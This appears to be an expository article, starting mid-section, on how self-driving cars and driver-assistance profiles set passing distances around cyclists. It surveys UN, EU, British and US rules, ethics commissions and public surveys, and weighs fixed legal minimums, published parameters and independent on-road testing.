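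Three feet is less than the legal minimum in British Columbia and well below the 1.5 m that Britain's Highway Code recommends. The British figure matters because Waymo's cars have begun driving autonomously in the UK, according to the cycling news site road.cc. Waymo may well use a larger distance there, but outsiders can't tell unless it publishes the figure.

According to The Robot Report, Waymo also asks cycling groups what they expect from drivers and uses the answers to adjust its tests. This gives cyclists some influence, but the company still decides how to use their answers. The two sides don't always agree on what was said. For example, Waymo denies telling campaigners that keeping out of cycle lanes was "too high a bar". It says its cars often circle the block to find a suitable place to stop.

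### Letting the rider choose a style

Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In the owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five speed profiles. Sloth stays at or below the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard follows the flow of traffic. Hurry and Mad Max drive faster and change lanes more often. Sloth arrived in October 2025 and Mad Max returned soon afterwards, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026).

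Tesla removed drivers' option to set a maximum speed when it introduced the profiles, and its head of AI confirmed in August that the option won't return (Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Confirms It Won't Restore FSD's Custom Max Speed Feature* (2026)). Drivers now choose a style, and the software sets the speed based on that style, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic.

These definitions don't include the gap to a cyclist, but a faster style affects the cyclist even if the gap stays the same. If the car in the reference case passes at 60 km/h instead of 50 km/h, the force of the air it pushes aside rises by 44%. A collision would change the cyclist's speed by 11.0 m/s instead of 8.4 m/s.

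A style setting can also change whether the car passes at all. On the narrow road in the earlier example, a car that may not cross the centre line waits behind the cyclist as long as the penalty for delay is below 0.78 points per second. If a relaxed style sets the penalty at 0.5 points and a hurried one at 0.9, the car waits in the relaxed style but passes the cyclist at a distance of 0.5 m in the hurried one, although the engineers may only have meant to shorten the journey.

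The main objection to such settings is that the rider saves time while the cyclist takes on the extra risk without being asked. One reply is that human drivers already make this choice whenever they overtake. Under the United Nations regulation on driver control assistance, they also remain responsible for the result when they use a supervised system. This reply doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, whose passenger isn't driving. Even in a supervised car, the manufacturer decides which styles to offer.

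A reasonable compromise is to let riders choose things that mainly affect the people inside, such as the route or how quickly the car accelerates on an open road. The passing distance, the speed of the pass and the decision to wait would be the same whatever they chose. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' planner has a similar safeguard, since users can change its driving style but not its largest penalty for collision risk.

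### Rules for automated vehicles

**United Nations.** The UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't in force yet. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do.

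The regulation requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It relies less on strict pass-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use and its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). The US has sought public comment on a parallel UN text, whose driving requirements the law firm Sidley describes as general and qualitative. Neither account mentions a fixed passing distance, which would fit poorly with this approach.

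A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one method is better. Two companies could therefore defend different passing gaps on the same road, as long as both were legal. The regulation also covers unreasonable disruption of traffic, which might worry a company whose cars wait behind cyclists. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, normal interactions such as slowing for traffic lights are acceptable. Following a cyclist until the road widens should count as normal too, but it would help if the guidance mentioned it.

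**European Union.** *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already applies to fully automated vehicles. Its performance requirements include "appropriate distances from other road users" and compliance with the country's traffic rules, but no specific sideways gap. A table of example responses lists yielding to or following a cyclist in the car's lane, and shifting within the lane for a cyclist in a cycle lane. It doesn't specify how far to shift, so a car in the reference case could move over by 10 cm or 75 cm.

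The regulation is much more exact about collisions. If a cyclist moves more than 30 cm into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision provided the time to collision is at least:

$$T = \frac{v_r}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here v_r is how much faster the car is going, β is its braking deceleration, ρ is the delay before it brakes, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. With the regulation's values for a car whose passengers wear seat belts (6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s), T is about 1.0 second, or 8.8 m, in the reference case. The cyclist must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The car must therefore be able to brake for a cyclist who swerves 9 m ahead, but the formula does not cover one who swerves beside its door.

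In an emergency, the software is not allowed to prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside. This rule helps cyclists, but it doesn't directly govern ordinary passing. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, complained that the draft regulation's tests focused on other vehicles and didn't sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

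The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets the manufacturer of a self-parking car specify its safety distance, its maximum speed (up to 30 km/h), and the smallest person the system can detect. One test places an object beside the car's path, closer than the safety distance, to check whether the car reacts.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the full framework isn't due until late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The government published a draft in June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS.

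None of the ten draft principles specifies a passing distance. Under them, vehicles should drive carefully and competently, show consideration for people at most risk, and not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. The first principle may matter most to cyclists, because it means vehicles should follow the Highway Code as well as the law. The Code's 1.5 m passing distance is only advice to human drivers, but a company whose cars passed at 1.0 m would have to explain why they should be authorised.

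Another principle, which affects planners that learn from people, is that data from human drivers should represent those who are unimpaired and attentive and who follow traffic rules. A company that trained its planner on recordings of ordinary driving, including close passes, would have trouble meeting this principle.

In the United States, the states regulate how vehicles drive, and their rules on automated vehicles generally rely on existing traffic law. A 2017 Texas law requires a driverless vehicle to be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws, and Arizona has a similar requirement. Automated cars in Arizona therefore have the same three-foot minimum passing distance as human drivers. Where a state sets no fixed distance, the developer has more freedom to choose one.

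### What ethics commissions and the public want

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) said that, in unavoidable accidents, people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. This appears to favour pedestrians over a car's passengers, but its application to cyclists is less clear because they are also part of the traffic. The commission also wanted guidance on programming these vehicles to be made public and reviewed by an independent body.

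An expert group that advised the European Commission dealt more directly with everyday driving in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It recommended that vehicles adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists so that they are protected as well as other road users. Since a collision harms a cyclist much more than someone in a car, equal protection means making collisions with cyclists much rarer. The group didn't specify a passing distance.

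Surveys of the public have mostly asked about extreme cases. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers, which is a reason not to leave the trade-off to buyers.

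*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative survey in Germany on a question much closer to passing distance. Participants used an interactive graphic to choose how an automated car should drive in ordinary traffic. They were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. But moving a car on a screen put them in no danger, so the result may overstate what they would accept as passengers.

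The British government has asked how safe self-driving vehicles should be overall. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard of a competent and careful driver and 39% opposed it, though respondents weren't a random sample of the public. The Department for Transport also commissioned six public workshops in three places, where participants moderately supported the standard but often found it ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, so the public might find it easier to say how much room a vehicle should leave a cyclist than how much risk is acceptable.

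A survey average would be a poor way to set the passing distance. Most respondents would probably drive more than they cycle, so the cyclists being passed would have little influence on the result.

### Fixed legal minimums

A legal minimum is easy to understand and applies to every company. It also removes the incentive to save time by passing closer than competitors. Existing passing laws largely achieve this, provided that the rules for automated vehicles make them binding.

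But lawmakers wrote these minimums for human drivers, whose passes the police rarely measure. A self-driving fleet can record every pass. If its actual gaps vary around the planned gap with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a car that aims for 1.5 m breaks a 1.5 m law in half of its passes. To comply in 99% of passes, it must aim for 1.73 m, which in the reference case means crossing the lane line by 0.23 m. Lawmakers would need to specify whether an occasional shortfall of a few centimetres is an offence.

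Companies can also treat the legal minimum as a target and leave 1.5 m on a fast road where there is room for 2.5 m. Differences in local law are easier to manage, because software can look up the law for each road, as Argo AI's guidelines proposed. The operator must keep that information up to date; a fleet in Spain, for example, would have needed new settings on 1 October 2026.

### Published parameters

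Goodall thought the public might accept the way software distributes risk if companies were open about it. Publishing the numbers would let cyclists, researchers and city officials compare companies and object before anyone gets hurt. It would also reveal a driving-style setting that reduces passing distance.

Deciding what to publish is difficult. A clearance weight means little by itself, and a learned planner may not have one. A target distance is easier to understand but can mislead, because the car may leave less than its target. A company could publish 1.5 m without realising that its cars leave cyclists only 1.35 m.

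Companies may also object that their cost functions are trade secrets. This is a fair argument against publishing the whole formula but a weak one against publishing the resulting passing distances, which anyone can measure with a sensor on a bicycle. A useful disclosure would give the share of close passes in each type of traffic situation, with new figures after each major software update. Results from different cities would still have to be compared carefully, because a company that operates on wide streets will look better than one that operates on narrow streets.

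The British draft principles include no such disclosure. Some respondents suggested a principle on explainability, but the government thinks it would fit better elsewhere in the framework.

### Independent tests of the outcome

An independent body could measure how much room a company's vehicles give cyclists, and it would not need to see the code. It could use the same test whether the vehicles plan with a written cost function or a neural network.

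The British government rejected a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. That is a good argument against a collision target but not against a passing-distance target, because testers can measure passing distance on every overtake. The government must already publish an annual assessment of how self-driving vehicles perform, which could include these measurements.

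A company could game a fixed test by tuning its planner to the test track, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. Unannounced measurements from ordinary bicycles on public roads would make this harder. They would also capture local conditions, although the testers would have to wait for difficult situations to occur. Each software update could make the results outdated, so the body would need to repeat at least a short version of the test after each one.

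In the EU's test for self-parking cars, the approval authority sets the criteria for passing, but the manufacturer chooses the safety distance. A company that declares 0.3 m therefore has an easier distance to keep than one that declares 1.0 m. To avoid this problem when vehicles pass cyclists, the legislature or a regulator that has consulted cyclists should set the required distance, and companies should be free to leave more room.
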